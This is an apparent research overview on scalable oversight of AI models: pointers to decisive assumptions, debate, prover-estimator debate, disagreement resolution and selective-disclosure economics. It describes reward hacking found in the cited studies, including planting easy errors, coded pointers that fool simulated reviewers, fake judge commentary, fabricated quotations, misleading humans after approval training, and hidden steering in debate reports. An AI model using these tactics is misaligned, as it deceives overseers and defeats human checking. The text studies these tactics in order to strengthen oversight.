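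An accuracy reward can still favour naming safe assumptions when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers accept or reject each one. A model that always names a safe assumption leads them to accept everything, so they are right 95% of the time. A better model helps them catch 30 of the 50 errors, but they also wrongly reject 38 of the 950 correct outputs. This makes them right only 94.2% of the time, so the better model gets a lower reward.

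If half the training outputs were wrong, and reviewers still caught the same share of wrong outputs and rejected the same share of correct ones, the safe pointers would score 50% and the better ones 78%. However, training on this balanced set may lead the model to overstate the chance that a named assumption is false, which the developer would have to correct using a sample of ordinary outputs. Another solution is to weight each mistake by how much harm it does.

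A model that writes its own outputs could also plant an easy error and point to it. The reviewer would quickly find the error and reject the output with near certainty, earning the model almost the full reward. A correct but difficult classification might leave the reviewer only 70% sure and earn the model 0.91.

OpenAI's separation of rewards reduces this problem but may not remove it. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI researchers comparing confessions to an anonymous tip line, except that the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward for what it did wrong. A model that planned ahead could plant an error and earn both rewards if the judge of its answers missed it. Training the pointers on finished outputs from a model that no longer changes would remove this opportunity.

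Some models may learn to flag something in every output. Saunders and colleagues had their critic write a critique even for a perfect summary, and used a separate score to decide whether to ask for one. A model trained to name the decisive assumption similarly needs a way to name none. When it says that no single assumption stands out, the reviewer could choose what to check. The model would earn a bonus for naming an assumption only if checking it led to a better decision than checking what the reviewer would have chosen.

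*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward of this general kind on agents that can ask a person for missing information. Its score penalises both unnecessary questions and failures to ask necessary ones. An agent that asks 50 questions to uncover four of five gaps scores 14.5%. Training a model with a reward based on this score improved both its questions and its success at the tasks, and the gains carried over between coding and database work. The result is encouraging, although a model may notice a missing fact more easily than a wrong assumption it has made.

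More checking is not always better, even when it takes no human time. In *Guessing Without Momentum*, Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) trained a model to check its ideas about the rules of unfamiliar games. It checked far more often but completed fewer levels within the time limit. In another experiment, they gave a model either general advice to check its work or a note stating the specific fact it had missed. On one game level, its next move matched that of a successful attempt in 8 of 16 trials with the note, in none with the advice, and in 1 of 16 with no help. A note containing the right answer gives more help than a pointer to what needs checking, but the results suggest that telling a model to "check your assumptions" is not enough.

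The procedure would also need far more reviews than people could provide. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used 64 sampled answers per training step and at least 150 steps. If each review took ten minutes, a training run of that size would require 1,600 hours of human review. Developers would therefore use another model as a simulated reviewer, and the trained model might learn to name assumptions that help that reviewer instead of people.

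Wang trained small models to solve school maths problems, rewarding them for convincing a judge model that didn't see the correct answers. One judge went from accepting 57% of answers to accepting 91%, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. Average accuracy didn't rise by more than 4 percentage points in any of the twelve pairings of model and judge. One accepted solution was correct until the last step, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

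An accuracy reward would block this trick, because convincing the simulated reviewer of something false would lower the reward. But the model could turn the pointer into a code, naming the height of the figures whenever it thinks the classification is right and the doll heading whenever it thinks the classification is wrong. A simulated reviewer that learned this code could make accurate decisions without checking anything, but the code wouldn't help a person. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with one of their rewards. Helpful and sneaky solutions seem to have developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning what makes a solution correct.

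Developers could make such codes less useful by keeping the simulated reviewers fixed, using several different ones, and having another model reword each pointer. They would still need to test the pointers regularly with people. Kirchner and colleagues' main results are somewhat encouraging, because training a model to write solutions that suited a small model also made them easier for people to check, at least in school maths.

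### Detecting an error and locating it

Before running a trial with people, developers could test whether a model can find known errors. FindTheFlaws, a collection of datasets by Recchia and colleagues, contains long solutions in medicine, maths, science, law, coding and Lojban, an invented language. For each solution, experts either confirmed that it was correct or recorded what was wrong with it. The researchers scored models separately on recognising flawed solutions and on identifying the error. The table gives the best model's result on each task.

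| Material | Telling correct from flawed (F1) | Identifying the error (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 93.7% | 80.4% |
| Graduate-level science | 79.9% | 69.1% |
| Maths problems | 87.2% | 87.4% |
| Arguments about whether code is correct | 97.0% | 76.8% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but the wrong errors | Not scored | 40.1% |

The columns use different measures, so the gaps between them are only a rough guide. Comparing models gives clearer evidence that recognising a flawed solution and identifying its error are separate skills. On the science questions, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at identifying the errors. A developer who used only detection scores to choose a model for writing pointers could easily choose the wrong one.

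The tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and current models would probably do better. The 40.1% may also understate what those models could do, because human experts matched the recorded error only 26.4% of the time on the same material. When experts disagree about what is wrong with an argument, a trial should accept more than one answer.

OpenAI's o3 model identified the first error in a flawed science solution 78.5% of the time when it was also given a correct solution, compared with 69.1% for the best model without that help. A model that labels training data can be shown the correct answer, so its labels may be better than the pointers it could write unaided.

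FindTheFlaws mostly records errors in what a solution states. The decisive assumption in the X-Men case could be missing from the text, so a test of pointers would need to include outputs that rely on unstated assumptions. It would also have to measure what reviewers do with the pointers.

### A trial with planted errors

A trial could give professional reviewers a fixed 15 minutes per output and randomly assign each review to one of four groups:

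| Group | What the reviewer receives |
|---|---|
| No pointer | The output alone |
| Random pointer | The output and an assumption drawn at random from it |
| Author's pointer | The output and the assumption named by the model that wrote it |
| Second model's pointer | The output and the assumption named by a different model |

Comparing a random pointer with no pointer shows the effect of directing reviewers to any one place. Comparing the author model's pointer with a random one shows whether the model's choice adds anything. The second model's pointer tests whether a model with different blind spots chooses better. The group without pointers is needed because reviewers will find some errors anyway. Similarly, when Aioanei and colleagues restarted failed games from a chosen point, the model completed the level in 19 of 40 attempts without help.

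The researchers should collect the pointers before planting any errors. If they planted the errors first, the models would tend to point to the obvious ones, which reviewers would catch more often anyway. They would then choose at random whether to plant an error in a named assumption, somewhere else or nowhere. In the customs case, an error in a named assumption might be a misquoted note to the toy heading, and an error elsewhere might be the wrong duty rate for the trading cards. All four groups would review the same altered outputs, so the researchers could use the group without pointers to measure how easy each error is to find.

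Experts should first confirm that each planted error is real and matters. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a good way to do this for research designs, in which reviewers see the original and altered versions side by side and choose the sounder one. They then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it was fair and consequential.

When reviewers in the trial reject an output, they should state what is wrong, and they should get credit only if they identify the planted error or another real one. The researchers would report how often reviewers reject correct outputs, as well as the separate catch rates for errors where the model pointed and errors elsewhere.

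The trial needs a second set of outputs in which the model made its own mistakes and experts have established the correct answer. Researchers choose where to plant errors, so planted errors can't show how often the models would point to real ones. McAleese and colleagues also found that planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than natural ones.

The researchers can then combine the two sets. In the earlier invented example, a pointer raised the catch rate by 30 percentage points for the errors it covered and lowered it by 10 for the rest. With those effects, reviewers would catch 6 points more of the real errors overall if the author's pointers covered 40% of them (0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 10), and 6 points fewer if random pointers covered 10% (0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 10).

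The loss elsewhere would take the most reviews to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in errors caught, the researchers would need about 385 reviews per group, which comes to 385 hours of reviewing across the four groups. Detecting a rise from 40% to 70% under the pointer would take only about 40 reviews per group. These figures are for independent reviews, so a trial in which each person reviews many outputs would need more.

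They also count only outputs with an error in the right place. If one output in ten had such an error, as might happen in ordinary work, the same test would take 3,850 hours. The researchers could run the main trial with errors in half the outputs, then repeat a smaller version with far fewer errors to see whether reviewers still check the named assumptions carefully when most turn out to be sound.

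## Can a disagreement between two models isolate one claim to check?

When a model names the assumption behind its own output, it also chooses what the reviewer will check. A second model can make that choice instead. If training rewards the second model for finding faults, it will challenge the output wherever a challenge is likely to succeed, and the first model can't steer the reviewer away from a weak point. Computer scientists studied this idea long before language models, as a way to check computations too long for anyone to repeat.

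### Halving a dispute

Suppose two models calculate the duty on a shipment with 1,024 invoice lines and get different totals. A clerk asks both for the subtotal of the first 512 lines. If the subtotals differ, the models disagree somewhere in those lines. If they match, the models disagree somewhere in the other 512. The clerk splits the half with the disagreement in the same way, and after ten rounds only one line is left. It might be the Wolverine action figures, taxed at 12% by one model and 6.8% by the other. The clerk needs to check only that line.

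The same method works for any computation that two parties say they have run. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a version by Canetti and colleagues in which a referee asks both parties for a short code summarising the computer's entire state at the halfway point. Each round halves the range of steps where the disagreement could have begun, so a computation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. By then the parties agree on the state before one step and disagree on the state after it. The referee runs that step to see who is right.

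This works only if at least one party is honest, an assumption that *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces to early work by Feige and colleagues. If both models wrongly tax the figures at 12%, their subtotals match and the clerk never looks at that line. The method also finds only one disagreement at a time. That is enough for a referee to decide which party is wrong, but a clerk who wants a correct bill has to repeat the search to find the disagreement over the trading cards.

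Locating a disagreement by repeated halving is harder with written analyses. In Canetti's version, the two parties run the same program, so their states can be compared after step 500,000. Two models that use different arguments to classify a figure have no common halfway point to compare.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a version for questions that people argue about in words. Two models each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and one model's gain is the other's loss. They assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, each model does best by telling the truth.

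In their example, one model recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would cover beaches, temperatures and much else, but this debate has narrowed to how long a passport takes, which the judge can look up.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large code change could narrow to one claim. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the code's author defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic then disputes one step, which calls a software library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version of the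 library. The judge can check the version number without understanding the rest of the code. "This code assumes that the company runs the documented version of the library" would be a good pointer for a human reviewer, and the author might never have thought of it.

The critic must also commit to a target. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which the critic says that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 contains the first mistake. If that objection fails, the critic can't switch to another lemma, because it has accepted everything before Lemma 23.8 and placed the mistake there. The debate continues until the judge faces a single logical step, perhaps one full of unfamiliar terms. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and say that only experiments can show whether people judge such steps well.

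"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six random pixels identified the digit 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole image, one honest and one lying, then took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest debater won 88.9% of the games when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% when it didn't. A model that classifies the X-Men figures should likewise have to state its reading of "only" before the critic attacks, so that it can't change the reading later.

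### Proofs that need few human judgments

Irving and colleagues also proved that, in principle, a debate between two models that both play perfectly lets a judge with limited time settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. If a single model presents an answer with its evidence, the same judge can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Counting the prime numbers in a huge range is an example of a problem that debate can settle. One model states the count, the other says which half of the range is miscounted, and they keep narrowing the range until the judge has to test a single number.

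*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the debate is about the output of a circuit with about a million logic gates.

1. One model writes down the value at every gate.
2. The other accepts the calculation or names one gate where the value is wrong.
3. The judge reads the name of that gate, the value claimed for it and the values of its two inputs, and checks whether they fit.

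The opponent needs 20 bits to name one gate in a million, and the three values take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits. More generally, for any problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

These proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who applies a fixed rule without mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions whether the PSPACE result applies to human supervision and argues that the theory should be built around learning. A winning strategy can exist without training ever finding it, as with the theorem about prover-verifier games.

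The proofs also give little assurance that the judge's answer to the last question is right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that formal analyses of debate define correct answers by the human's judgments. In the customs case, whichever reading of "only" the reviewer chose would be correct by definition. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that some parts of a hard research question will still be matters of judgment on which experts disagree, even after people split it up. Splitting the question helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole.

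Two models can therefore isolate a claim without settling it. They could quickly trace a dispute about the farming cooperative to how productivity is measured and still leave the judge with no way to choose between the two measures.

### Errors that nobody can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people played all the roles, dishonest debaters often made ambiguous statements and later picked whichever meaning suited them. They fixed this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. If a debater in a customs case said that the figures "represent humans", the opponent could ask the copy whether that meant "exclusively" or "mostly", and the copy would have to answer.

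They found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments. In these, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can say which step is wrong. Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is, in two steps:

1. It has no prime factor below some number X.
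2. It has no prime factor above X.

At least one step must be false. But if an honest opponent always knew which one, it could find the factors by repeating the process, and nobody is known to have done that. Halving fails here because the opponent has no subtotals of its own to compare.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge, but they built less obvious ones for every physics question they were studying. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that sounds reasonable, would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It argues for the sub-claim, then repeats the process. After enough rounds, it has either reached a true claim or collected enough false ones to support almost anything.

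To a judge, an obfuscated argument looks much like an honest one. In both, one debater says that a flaw is unlikely, the other says that there must be one somewhere, and nearly every step the judge checks is sound. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks a random step has a 0.1% chance of finding it, and would have to check 500 to have an even chance. Honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano drew parts of two honest arguments for their physics questions, and each drawing had about 30 steps but covered less than half of the argument.

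This is worse than the earlier output with twenty fairly safe assumptions, because even an opponent that detects with certainty that the output is wrong can't write a useful pointer. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls obfuscated arguments the main way debate could fail.

One remedy is to require the author to write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2024 that an honest debater with ordinary computing power can then win. But for the program with the library call, the author would have to document why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that a version of the argument people can follow may be far too long to write, even when the model's own reasoning is short.

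### Asking the opponent for probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, the author of an argument, or prover, still splits it into claims. The opponent, or estimator, only gives a probability for each claim instead of having to find the false one. The prover then has to pick a claim and say whether its estimated probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen claim until they reach something a human can judge.

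Suppose an argument needs all of twenty claims, one of them is false, and neither model can identify which. In ordinary debate, the opponent has to guess, and picks the false claim one time in twenty. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator can consistently assign each claim a 95% probability of being true and the conclusion a 0% probability, because one of the twenty is false. If the prover picks a true claim and challenges its 95% estimate as too low, the prover gains very little, because the estimate was off by only 5 percentage points.

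The author now has the burden of proof. A reviewer following the same rule would not approve an output just because nobody could say which of its assumptions was false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about this game. A dishonest prover can't do well on average, even with an obfuscated argument, against an estimator with somewhat more computing power. An honest prover wins if it knows the answer to every claim it makes and if its argument is stable. They measure stability with a number ρ:

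chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one claim is wrong

ρ is 1 for a conclusion that depends on a single claim and 20 for one that needs all of twenty claims. If each of the twenty has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion can be wrong up to 20% of the time. The paper's example is a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of those studies would have to be fatally flawed to change the majority, so ρ is 4.

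The honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks quickly as ρ grows, and the method saves little work unless ρ is much smaller than the number of claims in each split. The estimator's work also grows by a factor of 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of claims in a split. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion billion for twenty, so a long argument has to be split a few claims at a time.

If a correct argument is unstable, the estimator can defeat it, and the protocol rejects it as it would a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this safer than accepting a false argument. The first version of their main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of them corrected the definition in a version dated July 2026. The paper reports no experiments. For pointers, the need for stability again makes an output with one decisive assumption the easy case.

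### Looking for the crux together

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets models change their minds, whereas models in a debate have to keep defending their answers. The method borrows from double crux, a technique in which two people who disagree each look for a claim that would change their mind if they were wrong about it, and together try to find one that would change both their minds. In the customs case, the reading of "only" is a double crux. Customs would have had to accept "toys" if the word meant "exclusively", and Toy Biz would have had to accept "dolls" if it meant "mostly".

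Jiang and colleagues define a crux more loosely, as a disputed premise, step or sub-question. In their procedure, called Disagreement Resolution, two strong models act as consultants and answer a multiple-choice question separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning and does the following:

1. It lists every conflict between the two arguments.
2. It says who has the better case on each.
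3. It keeps its answer or adopts the other one, and states its confidence.

The consultants stop when they agree, or after five rounds. A weaker model then sees their final answers and reasoning and gives a verdict. The consultants therefore produce a list of conflicts rather than one crux, and the instructions don't require them to rank the conflicts.

In one example, the task is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once. Claude Sonnet 4 found the solution, (3 + 3/7) × 7. GPT-4o offered 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7. In the first round each model adopted the other's answer, and in the second both switched back. Claude did not list "whether all four numbers must be used" as a conflict until the third round, when both models settled on the right answer. A reviewer who was shown that question could have answered it in seconds.

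The experiments used 620 questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, three sets of expert-level problems. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions that exactly one consultant had answered correctly. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, and no people took part. The table shows how often the verdict was correct.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
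|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate opinions, no discussion | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 12.9 percentage points overall and in 10 of 12 comparisons. A judge who simply trusted the stronger consultant would have done slightly better than with Disagreement Resolution, but the discussion may still help a judge who doesn't know which consultant is stronger. When Jiang and colleagues balanced the questions so that each consultant was right about half the time, Disagreement Resolution averaged about 59% across the 12 comparisons and debate averaged about 42%.

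The judges contributed very little. The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often two models agree on the right answer after discussion. When they agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost never rejected it. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude's first answer was right 63.6% of the time, but after it discussed the questions with GPT-4o, the verdicts were right only about 38% of the time.

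It is also unclear whether looking for cruxes helped at all. Disagreement Resolution differs from debate in two ways: the models list their conflicts, and they can change their answers. No version of the experiment removed the list while still letting the models change their answers. The variations that Jiang and colleagues did try, such as making the consultants more persuasive or more eager to agree, made little difference.

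The method assumes that consultants try to be honest and that one answer is correct. Its advantage also disappeared with stronger judges, who did about 3 points better with debate. A customs lawyer may be more like those judges than like Gemma-3-4B. For such a reviewer, the consultants' list of conflicts before they agree could be more useful than the answer they agree on.

### Debate in front of people

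Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five conditions for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each person chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, such as US policy on supersonic aircraft, and then chose again after an exchange of arguments. About half started with a false belief about the subject. In the debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three short turns each. In another condition, one copy argued for one statement, true or false, and answered the person's questions.

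Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single advocate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so its final accuracy is less impressive than the 16-point rise suggests. Still, the difference between debate and a single advocate fits the farming trial, where analysts who heard only one side mostly adopted its view.

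Carro and colleagues found that combining people's separate verdicts improved accuracy more than having them discuss the debate. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the verdicts were combined and confident people were given more weight. In groups that discussed the debate afterwards, accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it.

Debate raised accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% when GPT-5.2 was the judge, but cut it from 72.3% to 47.5% when Gemma-3-4B was. Gemma was also one of the two judges in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, so their 49.2% result for debate may understate how well people would do with the same arguments.

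### Debate as a training reward

An opponent can also help before any reviewer sees the output. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The model learned to add text that looked like commentary from the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly every solution contained such text.

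Kenton and colleagues then had the same model also act as a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The table shows the best accuracy under each reward.

| Reward | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers known | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge's reward and a reward based on known answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on, which matters more than the 2 points because a developer without correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall.

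In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. A pointer is shorter than that anyway, but a short objection can still be dishonest. With an even weaker judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution. A human reviewer would catch this at once, but only by looking up the quoted line.

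Late in training, the critic also rarely conceded that a solution was right, even when instructed to. Training on this reward would probably teach a model to object to every output, so reviewers could not tell serious warnings from routine ones. Kenton and colleagues also tried using known answers to reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic learned slowly with this reward, although a separate test showed that it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. These experiments used only maths problems, which have definite answers.

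### When one objection is enough

A full debate may be unnecessary once the models are in use. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In three pairs, when a critic was added, the weaker judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected right answers about as often as before. A single critique gave nearly all of this benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

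In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked much less of the work itself when a critic was present, and treated the critic's view as testimony. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't separate these two causes, but an organisation could test for both in advance by measuring whether the second model spots errors that its reviewers miss, and whether the reviewers check what that model says.

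For customs work, the simplest arrangement would be for a second model to classify the figures without seeing the first model's answer. If one chose "dolls" and the other "toys", each would name the claim that would change its classification, and the reviewer would receive that claim with both readings beside it. Nobody seems to have tested this with human reviewers. It would give no warning when both models chose "dolls", which is quite likely if they were trained on similar text. A third model could then argue for "toys" regardless of its own classification, but this would produce many objections to correct classifications.

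## What if the model chooses the assumption to suit itself?

A second model can challenge an output, but many reviewers will have only the model that wrote it. If training rewarded that model for approval, it may point to whichever assumption is most likely to survive a check. A reviewer who suspects this doesn't have to ignore the pointer. Economists have studied how much a person can learn from someone who wants their approval and influences which evidence they check.

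### Two references and one phone call

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) analyses a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request. Only the speaker knows the two relevant facts, and the listener can check just one of them. In one example, a job applicant has worked for two previous employers, and the new employer has time to interview only one of them.

Suppose each of the two earlier jobs has a performance score between 0 and 1. Every value is equally likely, and the scores are independent. The new employer should hire the applicant if the scores add up to at least 1. The applicant knows both scores and wants the job whatever they are.

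The new employer could always ask about the earlier of the two jobs and hire anyone who scored at least 1/2 there. An applicant who scored *x* there is a wrong hire if the other score is below 1 − *x*, which happens with probability 1 − *x*. This probability falls from 1/2 to 0 as *x* goes from 1/2 to 1, so it averages 1/4. Half of all applicants score in this range, so wrong hires make up 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 of all cases. By the same reasoning, wrong rejections add another 1/8, so the employer errs 1/4 of the time.

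Now let the applicant choose which job the employer asks about, and raise the bar to 2/3. Anyone with at least one score of 2/3 or more gets the job by naming that one. If the two scores are a point in a square with sides of length 1, areas are probabilities, and the errors fill three triangles:

- the earlier job scored at least 2/3, but the total is below 1
- the later job scored at least 2/3, but the total is below 1
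- both jobs scored below 2/3, but the total is at least 1

Each triangle has a right angle between two sides of length 1/3, so its area is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/18. The three triangles together cover 3/18 = 1/6, so the employer errs 1/6 of the time.

The improvement comes from the higher bar. When the applicant chooses, the error rate for a bar *z* between 1/2 and 1 is:

error rate = (1 − *z*)² + (2*z* − 1)²/2

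The squared term on the left counts wrong hires, and the other counts wrong rejections.

| Bar | Wrong hires | Wrong rejections | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 25.0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| 0.6 | 16.0% | 2.0% | 18.0% |
| 2/3 | 11.1% | 5.6% | 16.7% |
| 0.8 | 4.0% | 18.0% | 22.0% |

An employer who lets the applicant choose which job to discuss but keeps the bar at 1/2 does no better than one who always asks about the same job. An applicant who shows a score of 0.6 presumably has nothing better, so the other score is between 0 and 0.6. The applicant is good enough only if that other score is at least 0.4, and the chance of that is 1/3. If the employer had picked the job, the chance would have been 60%. When the applicant picks, the chance reaches 50% only at a score of 2/3.

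Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that no rule can have an error rate below 1/6. Suppose one applicant scored 0.6 in both jobs and deserves to be hired, while two undeserving applicants scored 0.6 and 0.2, and 0.2 and 0.6. Each undeserving applicant can make the same claims as the deserving one, and will pass if the employer checks the score they share. The employer must risk either turning away the deserving applicant or hiring an undeserving one. In any such group of three, the chances of error add up to at least 1, and there are enough of these groups to make the overall error rate at least 1/6.

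A self-interested pointer can therefore still inform a reviewer who demands more of whatever it shows.

### When every assumption has to hold

In the hiring example, a very good score in one job can make up for a poor score in the other, but assumptions often can't compensate for each other this way. Classifying the X-Men figures as dolls at 12% requires both the right reading of "only" and figures no taller than 33 cm. If the reading is wrong, the classification is wrong too, however carefully the reviewer measures the figures.

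Suppose an output depends on two assumptions, each with an independent 90% chance of being true, and the model knows which are true. The reviewer checks one assumption and accepts the output if that assumption is true.

| Who chooses the check | Share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted |
|---|---|
| Nobody (the reviewer accepts everything) | 19% |
| A model that seeks approval | 18% |
| The reviewer, at random | 9% |
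| A critic that knows which assumption is false | 0% |

A model that seeks approval will name a false assumption only when both assumptions are false, which happens 1% of the time. A stricter standard for approval doesn't help, because the assumption the model names is true. By the same argument about groups of three, no rule that relies on one check and the model's own statements can get below 9%.

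A model's self-serving choice of assumption may therefore be useful for a forecast based on weighing several pieces of evidence, but if a conclusion needs every assumption to hold, the reviewer would do better to pick an assumption at random.

Real review differs from the model in other ways too. Setting the bar at 2/3 requires knowing how the scores are distributed, and a reviewer rarely knows how strong an AI model's assumptions usually are. The employer's check never goes wrong, but a clerk can misread a tariff note. The employer also knows that exactly two facts matter, while an analysis may rely on an assumption that nobody has listed.

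Finally, the employer fixes the rule in advance and sticks to it. Glazer and Rubinstein show that this commitment matters less than it seems, because when there are finitely many possible scores, the speaker can behave in a way that makes the best rule worth following even if the listener never promised to do so. But a tired reviewer may still apply a lower standard without noticing.

### Do people raise the bar?

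In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) had 540 students play a similar game with cards. A sender saw two cards numbered from 1 to 9 and made a claim about both. In half the versions, the receiver was supposed to accept if the cards added up to at least 11. Depending on the version, the receiver chose one card to look at, saw one that the sender had chosen, or saw neither.

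A receiver who accepts every sender with a card of 7 or higher is wrong for 15 of the 81 possible pairs of cards. A receiver who ignores the claim, looks at a random card and accepts the sender if it is 6 or higher is wrong for about 20. These error rates are close to the 1/6 and 1/4 in the hiring example.

Receivers earned significantly more when they saw a card, and who chose the card made no significant difference. Senders almost always showed their higher card. Receivers who saw a card chosen by the sender mainly judged whether it was high enough, while those who chose the card themselves mainly judged whether it matched the claim. People can apparently allow for a sender's motive when they have simple rules and get feedback over 30 rounds.

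However, they may not allow for it enough. In another experiment, reported in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues found that receivers responded too optimistically to evidence that senders had selected from a larger pool. Receivers made errors of similar size when senders concealed evidence, but selection was far more common and distorted their behaviour more overall. In the hiring example, at least, allowing for selection only partly still prevents most of the avoidable errors. Raising the bar from 1/2 to only 0.6 cuts errors from 25% to 18%, close to the minimum of 16.7%.

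### Training on approval

A 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues shows what self-serving evidence can look like. They trained models using a reward that imitated human approval. After the training, people accepted 47.9% of the models' wrong programs, up from 29.6%, and they also accepted more of the models' wrong answers about a text.

The models invented statistics and picked quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer. A reviewer could look up such a quotation, find it genuine, and still approve a wrong answer. The programs became harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests. In one example, a program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program the model wrote before training passed 58.3%, but it was easier to recognise as wrong.

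Later work casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that major bugs may explain much of the result. For example, the training software cut the stories so short that the model usually couldn't have found the answer, so it had to guess and argue persuasively. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim, though they did not repeat the tests with human evaluators.

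The critique makes the size of the effect uncertain, but the incentive to mislead remains. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct, and when those models were wrong, they misled people far less often. This is another reason to reward pointers for helping reviewers make accurate decisions instead of for winning their approval.

### True statements that still steer

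A model can also influence a reviewer without saying anything false or causing a wrong verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One model argues correctly that it is, but chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but may also form a view about who is to blame, which nobody debated.

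Holland and colleagues' mathematical version is a debate about a long computation. At each step, one model reports a probability, and an opponent can challenge any report that is too far off. Honest estimates vary slightly, so the opponent has to tolerate small errors. A model can exploit this by shifting every report slightly up if a hidden idea is true and slightly down if it is false. The researchers prove that a small enough shift barely affects the verdict, while the debate can reveal more about the hidden idea as it goes on.

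For example, suppose honest reports typically miss the true probability by 5 percentage points in either direction. Nobody could detect a shift of 1 point in a single report. But over 400 reports, the typical error of the average falls to 5/√400 = 0.25 points, so a steady shift of 1 point becomes detectable.

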